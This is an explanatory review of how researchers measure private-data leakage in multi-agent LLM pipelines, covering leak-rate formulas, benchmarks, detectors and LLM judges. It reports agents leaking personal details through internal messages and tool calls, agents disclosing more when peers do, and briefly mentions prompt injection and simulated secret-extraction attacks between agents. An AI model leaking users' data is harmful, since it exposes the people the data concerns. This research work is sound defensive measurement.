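# Measuring information leakage in multi-agent LLM pipelines: leak rates, task accuracy and the privacy-utility trade-off

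## What does it mean for a multi-agent pipeline to leak private information?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, defines an AI agent as a system that uses language models to meet a goal. The agent breaks a task into subtasks and works through them with tools such as a database, a calculator or an email account. In a multi-agent pipeline, several models or agents, each with its own role, pass information to one another. A planning agent might give a traveller's dates to a booking agent and the card number to a payment agent.

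A multi-agent pipeline leaks when a private detail reaches a model, agent or person that should not have it. Every hand-over can carry personal details further than the task requires. Researchers measure this with a leak rate, which in its simplest form is the share of listed private details that leaked, and they report it beside a score for how well the system did the task.

Multi-agent pipelines leak private information during use, whereas much of the older research concerns models that memorise personal data from their training text and later reproduce it. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, reviewed 1,322 AI privacy papers from a decade of leading conferences. They found that 92% dealt with either memorised training data or cryptographic protection for chats, and under 8% with everything else, including leakage by agents. Cleaning the training data does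 not prevent leakage during use because, as Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) point out in *PAPILLON*, users can still type personal details into a request.

### Why a weak model works with a strong one

Many of the strongest models run only on their providers' servers, so users must send the provider everything in their request. They can instead use a local model, usually a smaller one, on their own device or a server they trust. This keeps the data from the provider, but the answers are worse. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of model in *PAAC* on a benchmark of airline customer-service tasks, without privacy protection. The small Qwen3-4B completed 49.3% of the tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, running in the cloud, completed 88.7%.

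Delegation tries to get the benefit of both. The local model reads the private request and asks the stronger model only about what it needs help with. The literature calls the stronger model untrusted because the user does not want private details to reach it, however well its provider behaves.

Yuan and colleagues give an example. Alice has 1,234 dollars in the bank and wants to know how much will be left after she pays her rent of 1,000 dollars. If her device sends the question unchanged, the cloud model receives her name, balance and rent, and replies that she will have 234 dollars.

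In the PAAC system, the local model first replaces each of the two amounts with a placeholder, a typed token that stands in for the value. The cloud model then reads that Alice's balance is BALANCE and her rent is RENT. It never sees the amounts, so it cannot do the arithmetic, but it can still plan it and return the instruction subtract(BALANCE, RENT). The device looks up the real figures in a table stored only on the device, runs the subtraction and gives Alice the answer.

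This works because the plan depends on each number's role, not its value. Plausible false numbers work less well. Suppose the device sends a balance of 1,500 and a rent of 980. Yuan and colleagues report that the cloud model then does the subtraction itself and gets 520, without calling the subtraction tool. The device has a record that 1,500 stands for 1,234 and 980 for 1,000, but it has no entry for 520, so it cannot recover the right answer.

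Redacting private details can make a model less useful. Li and colleagues mention a user who wants a job application email based on a CV. If the names are redacted, the model can't use what it knows about them. Replacing names with placeholders causes the same problem. Yuan and colleagues concede that a cloud model planning a trip can't use its knowledge of a place if the sanitizer (the component that removes or replaces private details) has withheld the name, so the model gets stuck unless it has search or map tools.

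### What needs protecting, and from whom

A private attribute is one piece of information to be protected, such as a name, a diagnosis or an account balance. In PAAC, the user decides what counts as private using a checklist of categories, to which they can add their own. If Alice's checklist covers only amounts of money, her question contains two private attributes and the placeholder version reveals neither. If the checklist also covers names, the question contains three private attributes and the placeholder version reveals one of them, her name.

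The placeholders also reveal to the cloud model that Alice pays rent. Yuan and colleagues deliberately exclude this from their leak count because the model can't plan without each placeholder's type. *Ask Without Telling* (2026) treats the user's intent as private, and by that standard subtract(BALANCE, RENT) reveals a good deal.

A private attribute counts as exposed once it crosses the trust boundary, which for Alice runs between her device and the cloud. Everything on her side, including the local model and the lookup table, is supposed to behave as intended, and both *Ask Without Telling* and *PrivScope* (2026) exclude compromised devices from their scope. In PAAC, however, the tool receives the real values, whether it runs locally or remotely. If Alice's subtraction ran on a third party's web service, that service would receive 1,234 and 1,000 in the clear, but a leak rate computed only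 on text sent to the cloud model would still be zero. The AEPD treats calls to internet tools and services as partial outputs, which the user may never notice.

Most of these studies model the cloud provider as honest-but-curious, meaning that it follows the agreed procedure but may infer whatever it can from what it receives. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) justifies the "honest" assumption by arguing that a provider caught tampering would lose the trust its business depends on. In *Ask Without Telling*, the provider may store every message and analyse them together, so it can combine hints from several requests. *PrivScope* counts anything in the transmitted text as disclosed, whatever the provider's retention policy.

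The honest-but-curious assumption excludes a provider that alters its replies to draw out more information, and *PrivScope* also excludes prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. A low leak rate under this assumption therefore describes ordinary operation and is not evidence that the pipeline is safe under attack.

### Exposure, leakage and harm

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, distinguishes internal exposure, effective leakage and real harm. A leak rate covers only part of this. Internal exposure means that an agent has the data in its working text, often because its job requires it. Effective leakage means that the data crosses a trust boundary without authorisation, for instance into a log file or an outside tool. Real harm requires someone without authorisation to access the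 data or exploit it. Alice's balance is exposed internally when her local model reads it, and it leaks when it appears in the text sent to the cloud. Harm occurs if a fraudster gets hold of the balance and uses it to write her a convincing letter about her rent.

Leak rates measure how often private information crosses the boundary. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is a proxy for potential harm, and how good a proxy it is depends largely on what happens to the data afterwards. Mireshghallah and Li collected examples from 2025 of what can happen to data that providers hold. Anthropic extended its retention of consumer chats from 30 days to five years for users who did not opt out, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, and more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok became accessible through public links. These examples don't show that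 a given leaked attribute will cause harm, but a breach or lawsuit could expose a detail years after it reaches a provider.

### Three settings

The measurements come from three kinds of system, and the trust boundary lies in a different place in each.

In delegation, the privacy boundary lies between the local model and the remote one. Li and colleagues gave this task its standard form. The system receives a request containing private details and can use a trusted but weaker model, an untrusted but stronger one, or both. It must give the best answer it can while revealing as little as possible to the stronger model. Their pipeline kept leakage to 7.5% on real chat requests.

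Other studies look at agents that work inside one system and pass messages to each other. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a healthcare workflow in which a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that leaked no private information, but its message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record. An audit of only the final output would have missed this leak. Agent-to-agent messages and shared memory are internal channels, which the user does not see, and El Yagoubi and colleagues found leaks in them far more often than in final outputs.

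It is debatable whether such a message should count as a leak, since both agents may belong to the same organisation. El Yagoubi and colleagues count it because needless internal sharing gives an attacker more places to look and conflicts with data protection law. In *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) examine only actions that change the agent's environment or communicate with outside parties, to avoid penalising internal reasoning that never reaches a recipient. Under that rule, the medical record would not count until it was sent to an outside party.

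Agents can also belong to different owners, as when one person's agent negotiates with another's or many agents share an online community. The privacy boundary then separates each owner from the others, but agents usually have to share some information across it to complete their task. For example, two agents cannot find a meeting time unless at least one reveals something about its owner's calendar. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents become more likely to treat their own sensitive attributes as shareable when they see their peers disclose things. A leak rate measured in this setting therefore depends partly on the surrounding agents, and may not hold for the same model among different agents.

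### Which disclosures count

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum (2004) proposed that information should move according to the norms of the setting it came from. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the conditions under which it passes. Building owners expect tenants to give details of their finances, so under this theory a tenant who does so gives up no privacy, but it might well be a violation if the same details reached a colleague. To turn this into a test, Staab and colleagues give every sensitive fact in their benchmark an allow-set, a list of the people authorised to know it, and a leak occurs when the fact reaches anyone else. This makes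 scoring possible, but an allow-set records a single answer, and *Say Something Else* (2026) notes that people often disagree about what violates privacy.

Data minimisation is a narrower, legal principle, concerned only with whether the task needs the data. Article 5 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. The ICO, the UK regulator, interprets this as identifying the minimum and holding no more. The AEPD applies the principle to single operations. For example, an email agent needs the recipient's name to send a reply but not to check its grammar, and it has no reason to analyse the content when sending. El Yagoubi and colleagues define the principle using sets. Each scenario has a vault V of sensitive fields and an allowed set A, the part of V that the task requires. Any field in V but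 outside A that appears in a channel is a leak. The minimum can vary by model. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) looks for the least revealing version of a request that still gets a good answer, and finds that more capable models can answer well with more of the detail removed.

The two ideas overlap but are not the same. If a doctor's agent sends a specialist a patient's entire file when one test result would do, the recipient is appropriate but gets more information than necessary. Nissenbaum explicitly does not equate privacy with minimisation or secrecy, and she does not regard data leakage as a privacy harm in itself. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), which concerns agents' tool calls, requires a disclosure both to suit the recipient and to be necessary for the task. A postal address passes this test when the agent is arranging a delivery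 but fails it in a product-support request. A researcher who uses a stricter definition will find more leaks in the same transcript.

### Why a leak rate needs a partner

If Alice's device never contacts the cloud, its leak rate is zero, and for one subtraction she would probably not notice any difference. On the airline tasks, the same policy would mean relying on the model that finished about half of them. A system that forwards every request unchanged gets the strong model's full ability but leaks every private attribute. The leak rate alone cannot distinguish a careful system from a useless one, so researchers pair it with utility, a measure of how well the system did the task.

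Utility alone is just as uninformative, because an agent can complete a task and still fail to protect private information. In a pilot with an agent called OpenClaw, Staab and colleagues found 87 privacy failures in 240 steps, and 67 of them came on steps where the agent had completed the user's task.

Nissenbaum criticises the common habit of describing the two numbers as a trade-off. She argues that it assumes privacy means stopping information from flowing, when a flow that the task needs and the setting permits does not reduce privacy. Alice's placeholders fit her point, since the cloud model received what it needed for the plan and the answer was no worse. Staab and colleagues applied the same idea in their benchmark by checking that every task has a solution that keeps each sensitive fact within its allow-set, so no task requires an agent to leak.

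## How is the fraction of exposed private attributes calculated?

To calculate a leak rate, researchers list the private attributes in each task, count how many crossed the trust boundary, and divide that count by the number on the list. The rate therefore depends on which attributes are listed. The placeholder version of Alice's question, which still contains her name, has a leak rate of 33% if the list covers names and amounts, and zero if it covers only amounts.

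### Listing the private attributes

Li and colleagues took the list for their benchmark, PUPA, from WildChat, a public collection of a million real conversations between users and ChatGPT or GPT-4. They kept three kinds of conversation in which names and companies tend to appear verbatim: job and visa applications, financial and corporate matters, and quoted emails or messages. They split each conversation into single exchanges and used a language model to discard any that made no sense without the earlier ones. After they dropped exchanges with no private details, 901 queries remained. Of these, 237 came from conversations that earlier researchers had labelled, and 664 from conversations that GPT-4o-mini labelled for the new benchmark.

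To find the private attributes, the researchers asked a language model to redact each query, then used a text-matching rule to recover the redacted text. When the rule failed, for instance because the model had altered the surrounding words, they gave the model the original and redacted queries and asked it for the missing pieces. Removing duplicates left about three attributes per query. They redacted first, instead of asking for a list, partly because some queries contain a whole CV and a model can miss details in a text that long.

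A redactor that removes too much adds harmless words to the list, which can raise or lower the rate. Suppose a query has three real attributes and one leaks, for a rate of 33%. If two harmless words are added to the list, the rate rises to 60% when the system sends both and falls to 20% when it sends neither. Li and colleagues say that they still need to check the redactions by hand.

A redactor can also remove too little. One PUPA query is an email telling a colleague that a business contact has agreed to 1.75 instead of 2.00. The list for this query contains two people's names and a city but omits the agreed figure, which may well be the detail the company least wants to share. Li and colleagues concede that medical conditions and sexual preferences are harder to extract than names. Because the list and the redacted query come from the same pass, the redacted queries in their results have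 a leak rate of exactly 0%, whatever the redactor missed.

Yuan and colleagues start from a privacy policy. For each task, three models (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5) separately list the private entities in the query that the policy covers. The researchers keep every entity that at least one model listed, which makes omissions less likely but also keeps any entity listed by mistake. They then search for the exact text of each entity in what the device sent to the cloud. Because the list covers only entities in the query, it omits private values that first appear in a tool's output, and Yuan and colleagues point out that tools keep returning such values during a task.

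They define four privacy levels. P0 protects nothing. At P1, private content appears only in tool records or in files the user uploads, so the query contains none. The leak rate at both levels is zero by construction, so it isn't evidence that anything was protected. P2 adds standard identifiers such as names, emails and dates, and P3 adds open-ended categories such as products and search results.

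When the policy widened from P2 to P3, PAAC's leak rate rose from 5.6% to 15.7% on the airline tasks and from 5.6% to 16.2% on a similar set of retail tasks. On GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended questions for AI assistants, it barely changed (20.2% and 20.0%). The software was the same at both levels, but the policy changed both what it had to hide and what the researchers counted. A leak rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the policy. The average leak rates that Yuan and colleagues report cover only P2 and P3. Including the other two levels, where the leak rate is automatically zero, would have halved them. Their average accuracy covers all four levels, so the two averages describe different sets of runs.

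El Yagoubi and colleagues write the list into each scenario before any agent runs. The vault of sensitive fields has a median of 29 entries (range 21 to 39), and the allowed set has a median of 3 (range 2 to 5). Two experts in the field, such as a healthcare compliance officer, independently rated whether the task required each entry, from 1 (definitely not required) to 4 (definitely required). An entry was allowed only if both experts rated it at least 3. The experts agreed fairly well, with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, ranging from 0.75 for corporate scenarios to 0.82 for healthcare.

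This leaves about 26 forbidden fields in a typical scenario, against about three private attributes in a PUPA query. El Yagoubi and colleagues are not entirely consistent about the allowed fields. Their formal definition of a leak excludes these fields, but in a separate table of definitions they treat everything in the vault as unauthorised for internal messages. Under the second definition, a scheduling agent would leak by passing on the patient's name, which it needs to book the appointment.

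### From one query to a whole benchmark

Li and colleagues calculate a separate leak rate for every query. Their local model writes a new prompt for the remote model, and an LLM judge checks that prompt for each listed attribute, scoring 1 if the attribute is present and 0 if it isn't. The query's leak rate is the sum of these scores divided by the number of listed attributes. An attribute counts only once, even if the prompt repeats it. Averaging the leak rates over all queries gives the mean fraction, and their headline figure of 7.5% is one such mean.

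The alternative is a pooled fraction, which is the total number of leaked attributes in the benchmark divided by the total number listed. A case-level leak rate is the share of queries in which at least one attribute leaked. The three measures can rank systems differently, even when there is no dispute about what leaked. Suppose two systems handle the same three queries, which contain 2, 4 and 10 private attributes.

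| | Leaked from query 1 (2 attributes) | Leaked from query 2 (4 attributes) | Leaked from query 3 (10 attributes) | Mean fraction | Pooled fraction | Case-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 0 | 5 | 33.3% | 37.5% | 66.7% |
| System B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 28.3% | 18.8% | 100% |

System A leaks 50%, 0% and 50% of the attributes in the three queries, an average of 33.3%. System B leaks 50%, 25% and 10%, an average of 28.3%. Pooled across queries, A leaks 6 of the 16 attributes and B leaks 3. B is better on both fractions, but A does better on the case-level rate because it leaks nothing from one query, while B leaks something from every query.

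The choice of ranking depends on how leaks cause harm. If every extra detail does extra harm, B is the better system. If a single detail is enough to break a confidentiality agreement, A is better, because it breaks two agreements while B breaks three.

The mean and pooled fractions can also rank systems differently. A third system that leaks both attributes of the first query and nothing else would have a mean fraction of 33.3%, worse than B's, but a pooled fraction of 12.5%, better than B's. The mean gives every query the same weight, which makes sense if each comes from a different person and each person matters equally. But one leaked attribute then counts for 50% in a query with two attributes and only 10% in a query with ten. The pooled fraction gives every attribute the same weight, so it measures how much of the private information in the benchmark the provider received, but a few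 people with long CVs can dominate it.

The two fractions are identical when every task has the same number of attributes. *SwarmLeak* (2026), which tests groups of attacking agents, has five protected fields in every scenario and reports both a fractional rate and a case-level one. The order of averaging matters when scenarios differ in their number of attributes or runs. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, average over the runs and attributes within each scenario first, then across scenarios, so every scenario counts equally.

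Pooling lets Yuan and colleagues derive a lower limit on leakage. They divide a sanitizer's work into finding the private attributes and then changing them, for example by masking them or adding random noise. Let *r* be the share of all private attributes in the benchmark that the sanitizer finds. The rest pass through unchanged, so the pooled leak rate is at least 1 − *r*. If a sanitizer finds 90 attributes out of 100, at least 10 leak, however well it disguises the other 90. The limit holds whether the misses are spread evenly across queries or concentrated in a few.

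The proof assumes that the sanitizer leaves unflagged text unchanged. This is true of find-and-replace software. It is less certain for a model that rewrites the whole request, as in the PAPILLON pipeline, because the model might drop an attribute while shortening the text, without flagging it as private.

### Counting cases and channels

Papers define "leak rate" differently. Yuan and colleagues define it as the fraction of private attributes exposed, while Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, define it as the share of runs in which any sensitive item leaks.

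Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use both formulas in *PrivMeSA*. They built a system in which a hospital's local model consults remote specialist models about emergency patients, and they added invented personal details to each record to see which ones leaked. During training, the local model's reward depends on the fraction of these details it withholds. The "Leak" column in the results gives the share of cases in which it sent at least one.

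Their results also show how much the two formulas can differ. In a baseline where an untrained Gemma 4 12B consulted the specialists, the patient's job reached a remote model in 69.3% of cases, the employer in 61.8%, the next of kin in 72.8% and the home address in 42.4%. These rates average 61.6%, while the case-level rate, which also counts the patient's full name, was 94.3%. With PAPILLON running on the same local model, the job leaked in 21.2% of cases and the other three details never did, which gives an average of 5.3% and a case-level rate of 21.2%. The case-level rate is about one and a half times the average for the baseline and four times the average for PAPILLON, so no fixed factor converts one measure into the other.

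The length of the list affects the case-level rate too. Suppose every attribute has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others. With three attributes in a query, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. With 26, roughly the number of forbidden fields in a typical AgentLeak scenario, it is 1 − 0.99²⁶, or 23%. The attribute-level rate is 1% in both cases. These figures are only illustrative, because real leaks are not independent. But the case-level rate will generally be higher on a benchmark with long lists than on one with short lists, even if the agents are equally careful.

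A case-level rate makes sense when any disclosure is a breach, or when the records show only whether something leaked. But it can't distinguish a system that leaks one phone number from one that forwards the entire file.

In a system with several agents, researchers can also calculate a rate for each channel. El Yagoubi and colleagues define the channel leak rate as the share of runs in which at least one forbidden field leaked through that channel. These rates help an engineer decide where to put a filter, but they can't be added together because a single run may leak through several channels. For the system as a whole, they count a run once if any measured channel leaked.

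Of the paper's multi-agent runs, 68.9% leaked somewhere and 27.2% leaked in the final output. The paper takes the difference, 41.7 percentage points, as the share of violations that an audit of final outputs would miss. But 41.7% is a share of all runs, including those that leaked nothing. Among the runs that did leak, the audit would miss about 61% (41.7 / 68.9).

### When some attributes matter more than others

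All these formulas treat a social security number and an email address as one attribute each. This matters more because agents leak some kinds of attributes much more often than others. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built a benchmark of workplace tasks called AgentCIScope, found average leak rates of 84.7% for personal preferences and 17.1% for credit card details. An overall fraction combines the two, so a developer could lower it considerably by teaching an agent not to reveal people's preferences, without making anyone's card number safer.

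One remedy is to weight each leak by severity. In the weighted leakage score that El Yagoubi and colleagues propose, a leaked social security number or diagnosis adds 1.0, a credit card number 0.95, salary and other financial details 0.8, and an email address or phone number 0.5. An agent that reveals a diagnosis therefore scores the same as one that reveals both an email address and a phone number. Many patients would not consider those leaks equally serious, and different weights could reverse a ranking. The score is also a sum, so it can be higher in scenarios with more fields. Dividing it by the total weight of the fields on the list would turn it back into a fraction.

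El Yagoubi and colleagues provide the score for other researchers but do not report it themselves, because they recorded only whether each channel leaked in a run, not which fields leaked. Weighting requires a record for every attribute.

With such a record, researchers can avoid choosing weights by reporting each type of attribute separately, as Wang and colleagues did for jobs and addresses. Guo and colleagues do this on a larger scale. Their benchmark assigns every protected attribute to one of 39 fixed types, and for each type they divide the number of attributes leaked across all 936 tasks by the number protected. Readers can then decide which types matter. However, this produces a long table instead of a single number, and some entries are based on few examples, since the 2,771 protected attributes average only about 71 per type.

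### Timing and repetition

A plain leak rate is the same whether an agent leaks everything in its first message or later. Zhang and Yang, who simulate one agent trying to extract secrets from another, therefore measure leak velocity, which is higher when items leak sooner. In Shim and colleagues' version of the formula, an item that first leaks at the agent's action number *l* scores 1 − ln *l* / (ln *l* + 1), which simplifies to 1 / (1 + ln *l*). The score is 1 for a leak at the first action, 0.59 at the second and 0.30 at the tenth. An item that never leaks scores 0, and a run's velocity is the average over its items.

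Leak velocity is useful for comparing attacks or defences because it can show that a defence held out longer, even if it eventually failed. But it combines how much leaked with how soon, so a run that leaks more can score better. A run scores 0.50 if one of two items leaks at the first action, but a slightly better 0.48 if both leak at the third.

The two measures can also give different rankings of real attacking models. Zhang and Yang tested several against an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini. Something leaked in 42.7% of runs with GPT-4.1 as the attacker and in 40.5% with OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20B. Leak velocity was higher with gpt-oss-20B, at 33.8% against 33.0% with GPT-4.1, though both gaps are small.

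An agent may also leak repeatedly within one task. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) measures this with the share of tool calls in which at least one field goes where it shouldn't. A high share indicates that the agent leaked throughout the task rather than once. The measure's weakness is that harmless calls lower the share. Two leaky calls give a score of 50% if the agent made 4 calls, but 10% if it made 20.

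The result also depends on how many turns the test runs. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) follows conversations for up to 20 turns and counts the distinct protected values disclosed so far. In one group of channels, the average rose from 0.020 values per conversation after the first turn to 0.321 after the twentieth. Of the 311 first-time disclosures, 188 came between the first turn and the third, and 69 came in the last ten turns. A test that stopped after three turns would have found about two thirds of the total. Comparing these counts with an attribute-level leak rate requires dividing them by the number of protected values.

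Language models can behave differently each time, so researchers often run each task more than once and combine the results. Shim and colleagues average the runs, which estimates the chance of a leak on a single run. Guo and colleagues also report a union rate, which counts a task as leaked if any of five runs leaks.

The union rate can be much higher than the single-run rate. If a task has a 20% chance of leaking on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of no leak in five runs is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the union rate is 67%, even though the agent hasn't changed. In practice the rise tends to be smaller, because some tasks leak almost every time and others almost never. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, leaked on 32.5% of Guo and colleagues' tasks in a single run and on 46.0% in at least one of five. If every task had carried the same independent risk of 32.5%, the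 union rate would have been 86%.

A union rate suits a job that an agent repeats every week for a recipient who keeps whatever arrives, since a single leak is enough to expose an attribute. It doesn't show how often leaks happen, because an attribute leaked in one of five runs counts the same as one leaked in all five. The rate also can't fall as researchers add runs, so comparing one system's five-run union rate with another's single-run rate would be unfair to the first.

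All these rates come from a limited number of tasks. Guo and colleagues give each of their task-level rates a Wilson interval, a standard measure of the uncertainty in a proportion. For the single-run rate of 32.5% on 936 tasks, the 95% interval runs from 29.6% to 35.5%. Smaller benchmarks leave more uncertainty, even when no leaks are observed. Yuan and colleagues' airline benchmark has 50 tasks. If an agent leaks on none of them, the upper end of the interval is 1.96² / (50 + 1.96²), or about 7%. Attributes in the same task may leak together, for instance when an agent forwards a whole document, so treating every attribute as an independent observation would make an attribute-level rate look more precise than it is.

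## How do researchers decide whether an attribute got through?

Every leak rate depends on many decisions about whether an attribute appears in a text. Benchmarks produce too much text for people to read, so researchers leave most of these decisions to software called a detector. Strict detectors count only exact copies of an attribute, and looser ones also count rewordings.

El Yagoubi and colleagues give an example of the difference. Suppose a patient's record contains E11.9, a diagnosis code for type 2 diabetes, and an agent tells the billing agent that the patient is being treated for diabetes. Most people would say the diagnosis has leaked, but the message doesn't contain the code.

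### From exact copies to rewordings

The strictest detector searches for the attribute's exact text. *P2Skill* (Ryu, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts an identifier as leaked if it occurs anywhere in a request to the cloud model, regardless of capitalization. The search takes little compute and is reproducible, but it would not find E11.9 in the message about diabetes. Short attributes can also cause false alarms, since the name Ann occurs in "annual".

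*Contrastive Privacy* (2026) tested several sanitizers on 1,841 emails from the energy company Enron that mention its chairman, Ken Lay. Privacy Filter left his name in 225 of them. Cloud DLP removed it every time, but one email still said that its recipient had sold Enron shares for $101 million while encouraging staff to buy them. A search for his name would find no leak in that email. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that labelling agents' outputs by meaning revealed leaks that exact matching missed.

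A regular expression matches a format instead of a particular value, such as the three, two and four digits of a US social security number. It can therefore find numbers that are missing from the list. A pattern for diagnosis codes would catch E11.9 but not the word "diabetes". Regular expressions can also flag harmless text in the same format. El Yagoubi and colleagues mention an internal ticket number, TIC-987-65-4321, that looks like a social security number.

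Some researchers plant a marker in the private record, an invented string that would not otherwise appear. If the marker appears in later output, the agent almost certainly copied that part of the record. But an agent that summarises the record will probably drop the marker and keep private facts such as a diagnosis, so this check can miss leaks.

Named-entity recognition uses software trained to label names, places, dates and similar items from their context. It can find a name that fits no pattern, but it misses some items and mislabels others. Ryu and colleagues used one such tool, Presidio, to sanitize real chat requests, and it left 46.4% of the listed identifiers in place. Adding a second recogniser, GLiNER, reduced this to 22.8%. The pair also labelled the word "female" as a person in one prompt and a $34 charge as an age in another. A recogniser trained on medical text could label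 "diabetes" as a disease, but the researchers would still have to link it to E11.9 and to this patient.

Other detectors score how close a text is in meaning to the attribute and count a leak when the score passes a threshold. The message about diabetes would probably score high, but a sentence saying that the clinic treats diabetes might too, even though it reveals nothing about the patient. A high score may also reflect what an attacker already knew. *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025) applied its similarity measure to an attacker's background knowledge alone, without any sanitized text. By that measure, this knowledge already revealed 20% of the information in a medical dataset and 35% in WildChat conversations.

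Some researchers use an LLM to judge whether the text discloses the attribute. An LLM judge can connect a diagnosis code with the disease and check whom the sentence is about, but its verdict depends on its instructions. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), a leak counts only if the text reveals the core details of a secret completely and explicitly. The judge in *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) gives a score from 1 to 10, with a threshold of 9 for a leak. If the secret is that a patient has type 2 diabetes and takes insulin, "treated for diabetes" might not count as a leak under either standard. A judge that looks only for listed attributes will also miss what a reader could infer from other details.

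### How many leaks each detector finds

El Yagoubi and colleagues combined markers, patterns and an LLM judge, and tested them on 1,000 segments of agent transcripts. They measured recall, the share of real leaks that a detector finds, and the false positive rate, the share of clean segments that it flags. Markers alone had a recall of 8% and no false positives. Adding patterns raised recall to 18%, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. All three methods together reached 93.4% recall, with a false positive rate of 4.8%.

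Most of the improvement came from rewordings. In the paper's breakdown of leaks by detector, markers found 18, patterns found 24 and the judge found 184. These 226 leaks are a small part of the total, since roughly 3,400 runs leaked somewhere.

The judge's results depend on a similarity threshold, which the researchers set at 0.72 using 200 other segments, half of them leaks. This was the lowest value they tested that kept the false positive rate below 5%. The last column below is an illustration, not a result from the paper. It shows the leak rate each threshold would produce if exactly 10% of segments leaked.

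| Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | Reported rate if 10% of segments leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 12.4% | 97.2% | 20.9% |
| 0.65 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 17.6% |
| 0.70 | 5.6% | 93.8% | 14.4% |
| **0.72** | **4.8%** | **92.6%** | **13.6%** |
| 0.75 | 3.5% | 90.2% | 12.2% |
| 0.80 | 2.1% | 85.4% | 10.4% |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 78.7% | 9.0% |

The same agents could therefore appear to leak on 9% or 21% of segments, depending on a setting unrelated to their behaviour.

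The paper reports two different false positive rates for the judge alone, 4.8% in the text and 6.2% in a results table. The table gives 4.8% as the rate for the full pipeline. If the pipeline flags a segment whenever any of its detectors does, adding markers and patterns cannot remove the judge's false alarms, so the pipeline's rate should be at least 6.2%.

### String matching against an LLM judge

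Ryu and colleagues measured leakage with both a string search and the LLM judge from PAPILLON, using the same list of identifiers. These are some of their results on 600 requests from the PUPA benchmark.

| What the cloud model received | String match | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| The original request | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| The request with random words replaced | 66.9% | 73.6% |
| The request sanitized by Presidio | 46.4% | 49.4% |
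| A prompt from PAPILLON, using Gemma 4 | 78.8% | 71.3% |
| A prompt from PAPILLON, using Llama 3.2 | 26.3% | 28.8% |
| Text from P2Skill, using Gemma 4 | 15.6% | 15.9% |

In the first row, every identifier was present word for word, yet the judge missed 3% of them, so a looser detector can miss things that a strict one finds. When random words were replaced, the judge gave a higher rate than the string match, perhaps because it still recognised a full name after one part had been replaced. With PAPILLON on Gemma 4, the judge's rate was 7.5 points lower. Some of these differences may come from variation between runs, because the string-match rates for PAPILLON, P2Skill and word replacement are averages of three runs, while the judged rates come only from the first.

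The software that reads the judge's replies can also introduce errors. PAPILLON's code counts a leak only when the reply begins with "yes". While tuning PAPILLON's prompts for Gemma 4, Ryu and colleagues found 19,366 replies in which the judge began by repeating its instructions. In 12,856 of these, the judge then reported a leak, but the code recorded none. The bug also influenced which prompt the tuning selected. That prompt scored 89.13 on the official measure, which combines quality and leakage, but only 63.1 once the researchers counted the missed verdicts.

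### Checking the judge against people

Li and colleagues checked PAPILLON's judge on 50 prompts, half of which it had rated free of leaks. They gave five participants the list of attributes and the prompt written for the remote model, and asked whether they agreed with the judge's count. A majority of participants agreed with the judge on 43 of the 50 prompts (86%). Five of the seven disagreements (71.4%) were false alarms, where the judge had reported a leak in a clean prompt.

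Li and colleagues consider false alarms safer than missed leaks. False alarms are safer for a user who relies on the judge to block a message, but in a benchmark they make a system look worse than it is. Five false alarms among the 25 prompts the judge flagged would mean one flagged prompt in five was clean. The sample is small, and the 95% Wilson interval for the agreement rate is about 74% to 93%. The participants also saw the judge's count before they answered, which may have made them more likely to agree.

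Other judges make different mistakes. The *PrivacyBench* judge agreed with a human reviewer on 93 of 100 conversations but sometimes flagged partial disclosures that its rule excludes. The judge in *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, rarely raised false alarms but missed about 10% of cases, mostly subtle ones. It matched the majority of three annotators 88% of the time, while any two annotators agreed 84% to 86% of the time. Because people disagree this often, part of a judge's apparent error is uncertainty about the right answer. *MuPPET* (2026), which tests assistants in group conversations, reports higher agreement, 94% to 96% on 103 samples.

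### Correcting for detector error

Detector errors can push a leak rate up or down. The detector reports a share of the real leaks, equal to its recall, and adds false alarms from the clean texts:

observed rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

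In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend correcting an LLM judge's results for its recall and false positive rate, and estimating both from examples that people have labelled.

A detector with AgentLeak's figures would catch 93.4% of leaks and wrongly flag 4.8% of clean segments. If 5% of segments leak, it would flag 9.2%, because the many clean segments produce false alarms. If 80% leak, it would flag only 75.7%, because it misses some of the many leaks. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of about 42%. Differences between systems also shrink. If one system leaks on 5% of segments and another on 10%, their measured rates would be 9.2% and 13.7%, so halving the leaks would look like a reduction of only a third.

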